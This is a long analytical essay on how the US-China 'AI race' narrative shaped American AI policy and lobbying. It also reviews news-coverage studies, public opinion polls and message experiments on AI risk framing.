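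Companies also took the argument to the public. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political committee that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

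According to the AI Now Institute, companies in the mid-2010s began using the race narrative mostly to resist regulation. From about 2023, its supporters also used it to justify direct investment, subsidies and export controls that would strengthen the leading AI companies. The Biden administration had already begun providing such support, with conditions such as security measures and the use of renewable energy. Trump removed many of the conditions and increased the support. On this account, the change of president in 2025 was less of a break in policy than it appears.

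### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and is affiliated with Yale, examines the argument for deregulation. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed adds more to national security than any safety rule could. He asks whether deregulation would help win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real.

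The argument holds only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow development substantially, and moving faster makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three premises. He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country gives up protection for an advantage it soon loses. Good rules can speed up investment by clarifying what companies will be liable for. And a country without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks and disinformation now, biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody controls.

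To show that the argument is widespread, he quotes from hearings and from the companies' March 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without "European-style regulations". OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken competitiveness and national security, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic urged officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that, without enough energy, American developers might have to move abroad. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which invokes China for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

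The quotations show that the argument is common, but they are weaker evidence that it changed policy, partly because of their dates. In January 2025 Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Google's submission two months later welcomed that goal in the same words, so in this case the company took its wording from the government. Lobbyists usually present their requests as serving goals that the official they are writing to has already stated.

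Abiri also groups together people who wanted different things. Anthropic's submission asked the government to build the ability to test powerful models quickly, which is a form of oversight. Abiri presents Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that a pause would hand power to adversaries as encouragement to accelerate, but a person can oppose a pause and still want rules. He also includes in the same consensus Democrats who said that well-designed safeguards would strengthen American leadership. The Regulation Sacrifice is hard to disprove if support for rules and opposition to them both count as evidence for it.

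Abiri's point about how fast AI spreads also weakens the case for American safety rules, because they do less to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands if foreign developers can match an American model within months. He could answer that even a few months help defenders, or that this is why countries need to regulate together, but in that case domestic rules would not be enough. Much of his evidence that regulation helps innovation comes, as he notes, from research on environmental rules rather than AI.

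The "mutually" in Abiri's title is accurate only if China is doing something similar. In its July 2023 rules for generative AI, China dropped a draft requirement for licences before release and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. It kept content controls, algorithm filings and security assessments. The final rules were looser than the draft, but much less so than the title suggests. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence from China is more circumstantial, because its government deliberates in private.

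### One story for opposite policies

American politicians in both parties now cite the AI race to support whatever they are proposing. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) collected examples from congressional hearings, and the table adds others from company documents.

| Who | What they want | How the race supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie, Republican | Faster permits and fewer environmental requirements for mineral refineries | China builds faster |
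| Andy Barr, Republican | More coal production | Data centres need power, and China is building coal plants |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Tighter limits on chip exports | Selling chips gives away America's advantage |
| Nvidia | Looser limits on chip exports | America wins if the world uses its technology |
| Google | Federal rules that override state laws | One set of rules protects both security and innovation |

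People disagree over chips because they define winning differently. Some mean building AGI first, while others mean supplying the technology that the rest of the world uses. On the second view, every Chinese company that depends on Nvidia counts as a success. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China a reason to make its own chips. Both could therefore promise to win the race while abandoning much of Biden's strategy for winning it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) noted the discomfort this caused. By October 2025, security experts were angry that a government set on winning the race was resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

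Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that people use the narrative to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Even some Republicans have grown uneasy with the phrase. Representative Blake Moore said at a January 2026 hearing that it had become commonplace, and asked what strategies were behind it.

In July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post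 on X, though *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) says Microsoft shepherded it.

The letter argues that America leads by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and schools, so a single frontier model is a poor measure of leadership. It says open models make this cheaper, create competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The signatories admit that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or leak without outsiders noticing. They ask for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training resources, and no "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

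The signatories kept the part of the race narrative about American leadership but did not mention China anywhere in the letter. Naming China would have been inconvenient because the letter also defended Americans' access to Chinese models. One signatory, Mistral, is French. Fortune (2026) observed that President Xi was making much the same case for openness, and that Huang himself had once said China would win the AI race.

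The letter also suited the companies behind it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so having many open models is good for its business. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models and did not sign at first. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that OpenAI joined later, and by August Willison counted 235 signatories. Whether a company sells open or closed models therefore doesn't fully explain who signed. Only weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, so officials were restricting the best American systems while others asked them to spread American systems more widely.

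### Did companies persuade officials or repeat them?

The best single piece of evidence for the rival explanation is Cruz's opening statement at a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2016. He warned that ceding leadership in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have grave consequences for national security. This was months before China published its plan and well over a year before Zuckerberg testified. Transformer's starting date of 2017 is therefore a little late, and at least one powerful senator raised the concern without prompting from Zuckerberg.

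In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing and also found that officials and policy commentators largely drive the narrative, because they see AI's military uses as central to security and to ideological competition. In an earlier account of the race, AI Now Institute named the technology industry and the defence establishment as its loudest proponents.

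The two explanations predict different outcomes when companies and officials want different things. The government imposed the 2022 chip controls even though they hurt American chipmakers. That is hard to explain if officials just did what companies asked, although some companies, such as Anthropic, supported the restrictions. Company influence better explains the later loosening of controls, since Nvidia had lobbied for it and security specialists had objected. But Sacks and Krishnan also had their own reasons for wanting the world to use American technology.

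It is also hard to separate industry from government, because some people have worked in both. Schmidt ran Google and then a government commission. Kratsios worked in Trump's first White House, went to Scale AI and returned to government. People like them took the same beliefs from one job to the next, so they and industry did not have to persuade each other.

The most plausible account is that officials already saw China as a rival, and that companies and researchers linked this rivalry to specific policies. Companies cited it in their requests about privacy, copyright and state laws, while people worried about AGI cited it to argue for policies on chips. Without these groups, Washington would probably still have competed with China in AI, but it might have used that competition to justify different policies.

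### Where the story failed

Studies of influence tend to focus on successes, so cases in which politicians heard the race argument and voted against it are useful. The clearest is the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate dropped almost unanimously in July 2025. Its supporters had warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China. The House had accepted the moratorium as part of a huge budget bill, so that vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted it.

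The idea had more support than that vote suggests. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Senator Todd Young saw a moratorium as a way to force Congress to write national rules, and that Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible, said the idea was not going away. Quartz reported that a second attempt failed later that year, although technology companies had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes as a further attempt to override state laws on frontier AI after Congress had refused. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress, and Republicans remained divided. When the White House presented its plans in March 2026, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* quoted Senator Josh Hawley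 calling for a ban on AI chatbots for minors.

California is a more ambiguous case. Opponents of SB 1047 used the China argument, and the governor vetoed the bill, but some of his stated objections were about its design.

The race narrative has been more effective with decisions a president can make alone, such as imposing or loosening chip controls or revoking an earlier order. It also helped win funding from Congress, where members cited competition with China when they argued for the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. It was less effective at persuading legislators to take protections away from their own constituents. These are only a handful of decisions, and party loyalty or the details of each bill may explain some of them.

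State legislators had begun to regulate AI before any of this. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*Policy & Internet*, January 2026), examines how those early laws passed and when they divided the parties. It draws on a survey of 129 legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and on debates in the Idaho, Illinois and Colorado legislatures between 2019 and 2022.

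In the survey, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, when the alternative was that the risks would not be too hard to address. But the parties disagreed about what to do, as 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favored formal government regulation.

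The debates in state legislatures followed the same pattern. An Idaho bill at first required proof that algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial were free of bias. When opponents objected, its Republican sponsor emphasised transparency instead, and the legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. The bail industry, which these algorithms threatened, had helped to draft the bill. In Illinois, legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed a requirement to report applicants' race and ethnicity. In Colorado, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The next year, some of the same Republicans supported limits on facial recognition.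 Academics testified in favour of the limits, and the developers were largely alone in opposing them.

Jacobson and colleagues call one tactic "subsystem shopping". A bill's supporters choose the existing policy area where it has the best chance, such as education or privacy, and avoid areas where the parties already have fixed positions. Jacobson and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for the same bill but expect it to lead to opposite results. Republicans may accept a weak rule to prevent a stronger one, while Democrats accept it as a first step. The agreements that Stix and Maas recommend may therefore last only until somebody proposes the next step.

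The study did not examine competition with China, but the race narrative resembles the vague risks those legislators agreed on. Nearly everyone in Congress can accept that America should lead, and Meeks and Guthrie can both say so at hearings in the same month. They disagree once somebody proposes a specific policy. The race narrative also ties AI to the military, and the survey suggests this could widen the division. Among the state legislators, 65% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits.

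Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted answered the survey. The case studies predate ChatGPT's effect on politics and cover only bills that passed. The researchers think the period of easy cooperation has been ending since 2022, as developers organise their lobbying and legislators move from general concern to stronger rules. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their attitude to AI and found a striking partisan split, though its reporter calls the method subjective.

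## What news coverage and opinion surveys show

Few voters read executive orders or manifestos, so much of what they know about the dangers of AI comes from the news. AlgorithmWatch and Noema raise the concern that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. If it does, news coverage is a good place to look for the effect.

### Which risks reach the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles from online outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 921,057 links they collected, 178,172 led to sites on a curated list of news outlets. They could download only 31,252 of these articles because the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles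 as describing harm from AI and summarized each harm. It then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its choices closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned four of the categories. One article could mention several.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
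|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Britain | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |

Loss of control belongs to a fifth category, unsafe or failing AI systems, which appeared in about 20% of articles in Israel and the United States and in a smaller share elsewhere. These figures overstate the attention to loss of control because the category also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Reporters might have written more about wages or policing without warnings of extinction, but those warnings did not dominate the news, even though the period includes the open letters of 2023.

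The national differences are harder to interpret. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South African outlets stress economic and social harm because social justice matters so much there, but they acknowledge that they lack local expertise. The Indian sample excludes articles in Hindi and other Indian languages.

The researchers also sorted the 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, more than any other group. They mentioned economic, social and environmental harm in 25.7%, compared with 40.2% for centre-right outlets. The figures for right-wing outlets are based on about 460 articles.

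The percentages do not show the disagreement about who is doing the harm. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a pregnant woman because facial recognition had misidentified her. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, and about Google's Gemini portraying America's founders as people of colour. All of these count as discrimination, but a law that satisfied one group of readers might well anger the other.

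None of the seven categories is about a rival country getting ahead, so the counts don't measure how often the press told the race narrative. Allaham and colleagues do cite a 2018 study of British media, in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy.

### What a count of frames leaves out

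*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a much larger collection of texts with interviews. The texts were 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. Software represented each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, placing words used in similar contexts close together. It then looked for recurring clusters, which the researchers named after the words nearest each cluster's centre. One news cluster, "China Rising", lay near "geopolitical" and "tightening", and another, on campaigns about existential risk, lay near "doomsday".

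Anthis and colleagues call these clusters "atomic frames", building blocks that people combine in different ways. An entrepreneur might mention AI chips alongside a new industrial revolution, while a critic might mention them alongside fear of uncontrolled AI. Counting the chip cluster would treat the two alike. A narrative also needs a cause, a culprit and a remedy, and software that counts clusters can't detect how a writer connects them.

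The researchers held 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, recruiting them through LinkedIn events. Many interviewees struggled to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society. A salesman of AI customer-service tools said people keep building on each other's work, so "no one has full accountability". Others blamed the data, or the people who use the technology. When a choice involved trade-offs, the interviewees consistently thought somebody else should make it. Developers' vagueness about accountability in their published documents may therefore reflect how people in the industry think, as well as what their lawyers prefer.

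Interviewees discussing whether to slow AI down or speed it up usually stressed either the risks or the benefits, not both. Anthis and colleagues think this simplification could make warnings backfire. If a campaigner says that governments must regulate superintelligence because it is coming, investors might remember only that it is coming and put money into building it. The researchers cite Sam Altman's 2023 remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop such systems, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

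If audiences often accept the warning about danger but reject the proposed remedy, that would support the absorption hypothesis. But Anthis and colleagues did not measure the effects of any message, and Altman's remark is one man's account, in which he may have been partly teasing a critic.

### How Americans answer questions about the race

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important for their country to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. When Pew asked which country was more advanced, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% thought they were equal and 33% were not sure.

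Politicians often talk of protecting America's lead in AI, but only about one American in eight thinks the country has one. Believing China is ahead does not seem to make people care more about American leadership. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%). Women differed from men in the same way. These are comparisons between groups, so the pattern might not hold for individuals.

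RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) portrays the public as more competitive. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6, including 37% who gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a contest America must win was "a resounding yes".

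Much of the difference comes from the cutoff each organization used. Pew's 43% leaves out people who said "somewhat important", and including them brings the total to 77%, slightly above RAND's 72%. Neither question asked people to give anything up, so someone could rate both American leadership and clean water a 10.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but were no more worried about China leading. It infers that many Americans want the technology's benefits, while worry about Chinese leadership comes from a broader sense of rivalry. This explanation fits the data, though respondents weren't asked for their reasons.

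Two other surveys did make people choose. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants government action against catastrophic risks from AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters that June for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the table, words in quotation marks come from the pollsters' reports and the rest is paraphrase.

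| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is it for America to be "the world leader in AI development and use", from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest")? | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for America "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence"? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
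| Swartz, April 2026 | Should America have stricter rules for AI, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban a local data centre, or allow it with no AI-specific rules? | 57% ban |
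| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban a local data centre, or allow it with mandatory safeguards? | 38% ban, 47% allow |

The ban was worded identically in both data-centre questions, but support for it fell by 19 points when people could choose a data centre with safeguards instead. A campaigner could quote the 57% as evidence that Americans want to stop data centres, and a developer could quote the 47% as evidence that they don't.

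Swartz reports that in Change Research's March 2025 survey, majorities of voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but a majority also preferred stricter rules even if those made American companies less competitive. The RAND and Change Research results therefore do not contradict each other, since most people want both a lead and rules, and most prefer the rules when they have to choose.

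That choice may have required little sacrifice from them, however. If most voters shared the view in Pew's survey, few thought America had a lead to lose. The question also included only the possibility that China might take the lead, not what China would do with it. Someone who had just heard the argument for a decisive strategic advantage might answer differently. Only an experiment that randomly varies the argument could show by how much.

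The AI Policy Institute's largest majorities partly reflect how it described the options. It presented the standards as preventing AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, and the option without regulation as leaving all responsibility to users. Only 8% chose the option without regulation. None of the six questions that compared safeguards with an alternative mentioned a lead over China. A majority supported federal oversight in all eight ways of asking about it, but support ranged from 59% to 78%, so the exact size of the majority means little. Voters also preferred standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%, which supports the case for pacing more than the case for prohibition.

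### Two proposals at a time, in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder to want everything at once. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. These proposals had three features:

- the purpose, either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI";
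- who would write the rules, either "government authorities" or "technology firms";
- whether the rules would be national or international.

The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and answered the question "Which of these two proposals for regulating AI in [thematic area] do you prefer?" The proposals' features varied at random, so the researchers could compare how often people chose proposals aimed at safety and those aimed at innovation, with the effects of the other features averaged out.

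Overall, people chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56% of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The table shows each preference in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a difference that the researchers could not reliably distinguish from zero.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
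|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Neither the Chinese nor the Indian result on safety is statistically significant, but for different reasons. The Chinese estimate is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so any preference for safety over innovation there is probably small. The Indian estimate is much less certain because a few respondents with little schooling represent a large part of the population.

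Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, and had the clearest preference for governments over companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth. Chinese respondents were also the most optimistic about AI. Some may have been careful about what they told pollsters, though it is not obvious which answer about safety a careful respondent would have given.

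Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's views follow their country's competitive position. The result is a problem for the shared-danger hypothesis, because Americans put safety well ahead of innovation but showed no clear preference for pursuing it jointly with other countries. But the proposals didn't mention a rival, so "international" could mean rules with allies or rules with China. They also didn't indicate whether other countries would obey the rules, which is what people would most need to know in an assurance game.

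About 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. Leaving those respondents out made the preferences slightly stronger, so careless answers do not explain the results.

### Why policy can differ from public opinion

People least liked the combination of innovation as the goal, companies in charge and national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this close to current American policy and conclude that policy and public preferences are systematically misaligned. "Misaligned" is a little strong, since people chose innovation 44% of the time and on average supported even the less popular features. Still, the gap appears in the AI Policy Institute's polling too. Only 16% of voters, and no more than 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet President Trump issued an order meant to override state laws.

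A policy can differ from what people want if few of them base their vote on it. None of these surveys measured salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, but many people do not seem to follow AI closely. A third of Pew's respondents could not say which country was ahead. Only 23% of people in the seven-country study answered three basic questions correctly. One of the questions was to pick out Anthropic as the AI company from a list that included the shipping firm Maersk. Politicians risk little by ignoring an opinion that voters seldom think about, especially when companies are lobbying for the opposite. The Senate sided with the public when it dropped the moratorium on state laws, but by then child-safety campaigners and musicians had drawn attention to the vote.

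Partisanship explains less of public opinion on AI than the arguments in Congress might suggest. Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions. In the seven-country study, political leaning made little difference to which proposals people chose. The parties differ more over the race, and Pew found a 20-point gap between them on American leadership. A Republican president who promises to win the race therefore offers his voters something they want, even if many of them would also like stricter rules. They are unlikely to leave him over those rules, because they chose his party for many other reasons.

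The people who make policy may also want different things from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and well-paid professionals are not the same as ministers or senators. The difference could help explain why governments favour innovation more than their publics do, but not why American policy leaves so much to companies, because the same professionals preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than other people did, by 8.6 points.

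## Experiments that vary the message

Polls measure what people think about an AI race, but only experiments that vary the message can test whether a different account of the danger would change their minds. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study did not test this, because it varied the proposed policies but not the arguments for them.

### Three articles about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report the closest test of the race narrative, which is also one of the oldest. They surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov in June 2018. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A comparison group read nothing more, and the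 rest each read one of three short news articles.

| Article | Argument | Person quoted | Change in policy preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead of China | America should invest heavily in AI | A senior National Security Council official | None found |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | Less support for military investment |
| Common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and people should use AI for the good of all | Stephen Hawking | None found |

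Respondents then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

Only the article on the risks of an arms race clearly changed opinion. Zhang and Dafoe write in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter of their report on this experiment, that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. They don't define the percentage there, and in the report's summary they write that the article "slightly decreases" support. They would probably not call the change slight if more than a quarter of supporters had changed their minds. The figure may be a fraction of a point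 on an agreement scale, so it is safer to treat the effect as real but modest. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 500 people, and the experiment could have missed small effects of the other two articles.

The article on risks made people less keen to race but not noticeably keener to cooperate. Most respondents didn't see these as alternatives. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as others to want cooperation with China. Those who read the article on risks were more likely to see a conflict between the two. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that campaigners need to explain the trade-off, especially that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

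The common-humanity article came closest to a shared account of danger, and it had no measurable effect. That fits the historical cases in which Sears saw appeals to humanity fail, but a single article is weak evidence. It also quoted Hawking, while the successful article quoted Musk, who may have been more persuasive on this subject. Both articles warned of war between countries. No participant read that the winner of the race might lose control of its own AI, the belief that would remove the reason to win.

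The design also cannot show how much harm the race narrative does, because the comparison group had read it too. That may be why the article about staying ahead of China had no effect. Participants had already read that two powers were spending billions on an arms race, so an official's call to keep up may have added little.

Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that America and China could cooperate on various AI problems. The average answer was 48% for making AI systems safe and consistent with human values, and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. In an assurance game these estimates matter at least as much as support for cooperation. An article with evidence that China would keep an agreement might have had more effect than any of the three articles.

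All of this happened more than four years before ChatGPT, when an American could reasonably think of an AI arms race as a prediction. No replication appears to have been published. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the closest recent study, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and territories, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. It compares support for different military uses of AI but doesn't test whether a warning about the race changes anyone's mind.

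### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people to test the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They published their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to count.

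Participants saw five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

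Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. Worry about present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, also on a five-point scale, and did not change reliably in the third.

One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But they also rated those harms as somewhat more likely. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop in impact fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the rise in likelihood fell well short. Neither effect appeared in the third and largest experiment.

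Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This is probably because a ten-point scale can't capture how much worse human extinction would be than a biased hiring program.

The distraction claim therefore looks mostly wrong for individuals, at least in the minutes after they read a few headlines. But the measures favored this conclusion, because respondents could report more worry about extinction without lowering their other ratings.

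Legislatures and foundations do have to choose which dangers to address. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition, and a foundation has a limited amount of money to give. Critics of the extinction story are often talking about this kind of attention, which a survey of individuals cannot measure. The British government made such a choice when it decided that its AI Security Institute would not work on bias, though nothing suggests that headlines about extinction caused the decision. A better test would compare grants and hearings before and after a burst of publicity such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023, though other events that year would make the result harder to interpret.

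The public's undiminished worry about bias may also fail to reach politicians. *Is technology governance changing* (2024), a study of how attention to AI moves between the public and policymakers, found that the public influences policymakers only when it discusses AI's economic side. It found no special role for the public in drawing attention to ethical problems. If that is right, campaigners against AI's present harms could lose influence in a legislature even if their support among voters stayed the same.

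### What moves people to act

Campaigners ask instead what would get a worried person to sign something or call a representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

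Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers say these messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

These reasons are plausible, but the survey did not test them or measure whether any message changed people's views. Asking people to choose between messages always produces a winner and a loser, even if all 18 messages are useless or all 18 are effective. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also greatly lower a theme's average. A single message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the mental health average.

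A British trial had a stronger design. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. The results are known mainly from a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. According to the essay, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

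The leading harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably ranks the harms against one another. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't show how many readers it moved. The essay also gives only a total for the petition, so a reader can't tell which harms produced the signatures. Its author reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the researchers assigned people to topics, not emotions, and people already inclined to act may simply get angry more easily. The author is also arguing a case, and relies on a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, describe such concern as steady at around 60% in various polls.

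Still, extinction ranked at or near the bottom in both countries, even though the methods were different. Jobs came first in the American survey but well behind the environment in Britain. The Americans had no environmental messages to choose from, and choosing the most compelling sentence is different from deciding to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared about their jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

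In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Good news made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. A company that advertises cleaner data centres could therefore undo some of what campaigners achieve by talking about electricity bills.

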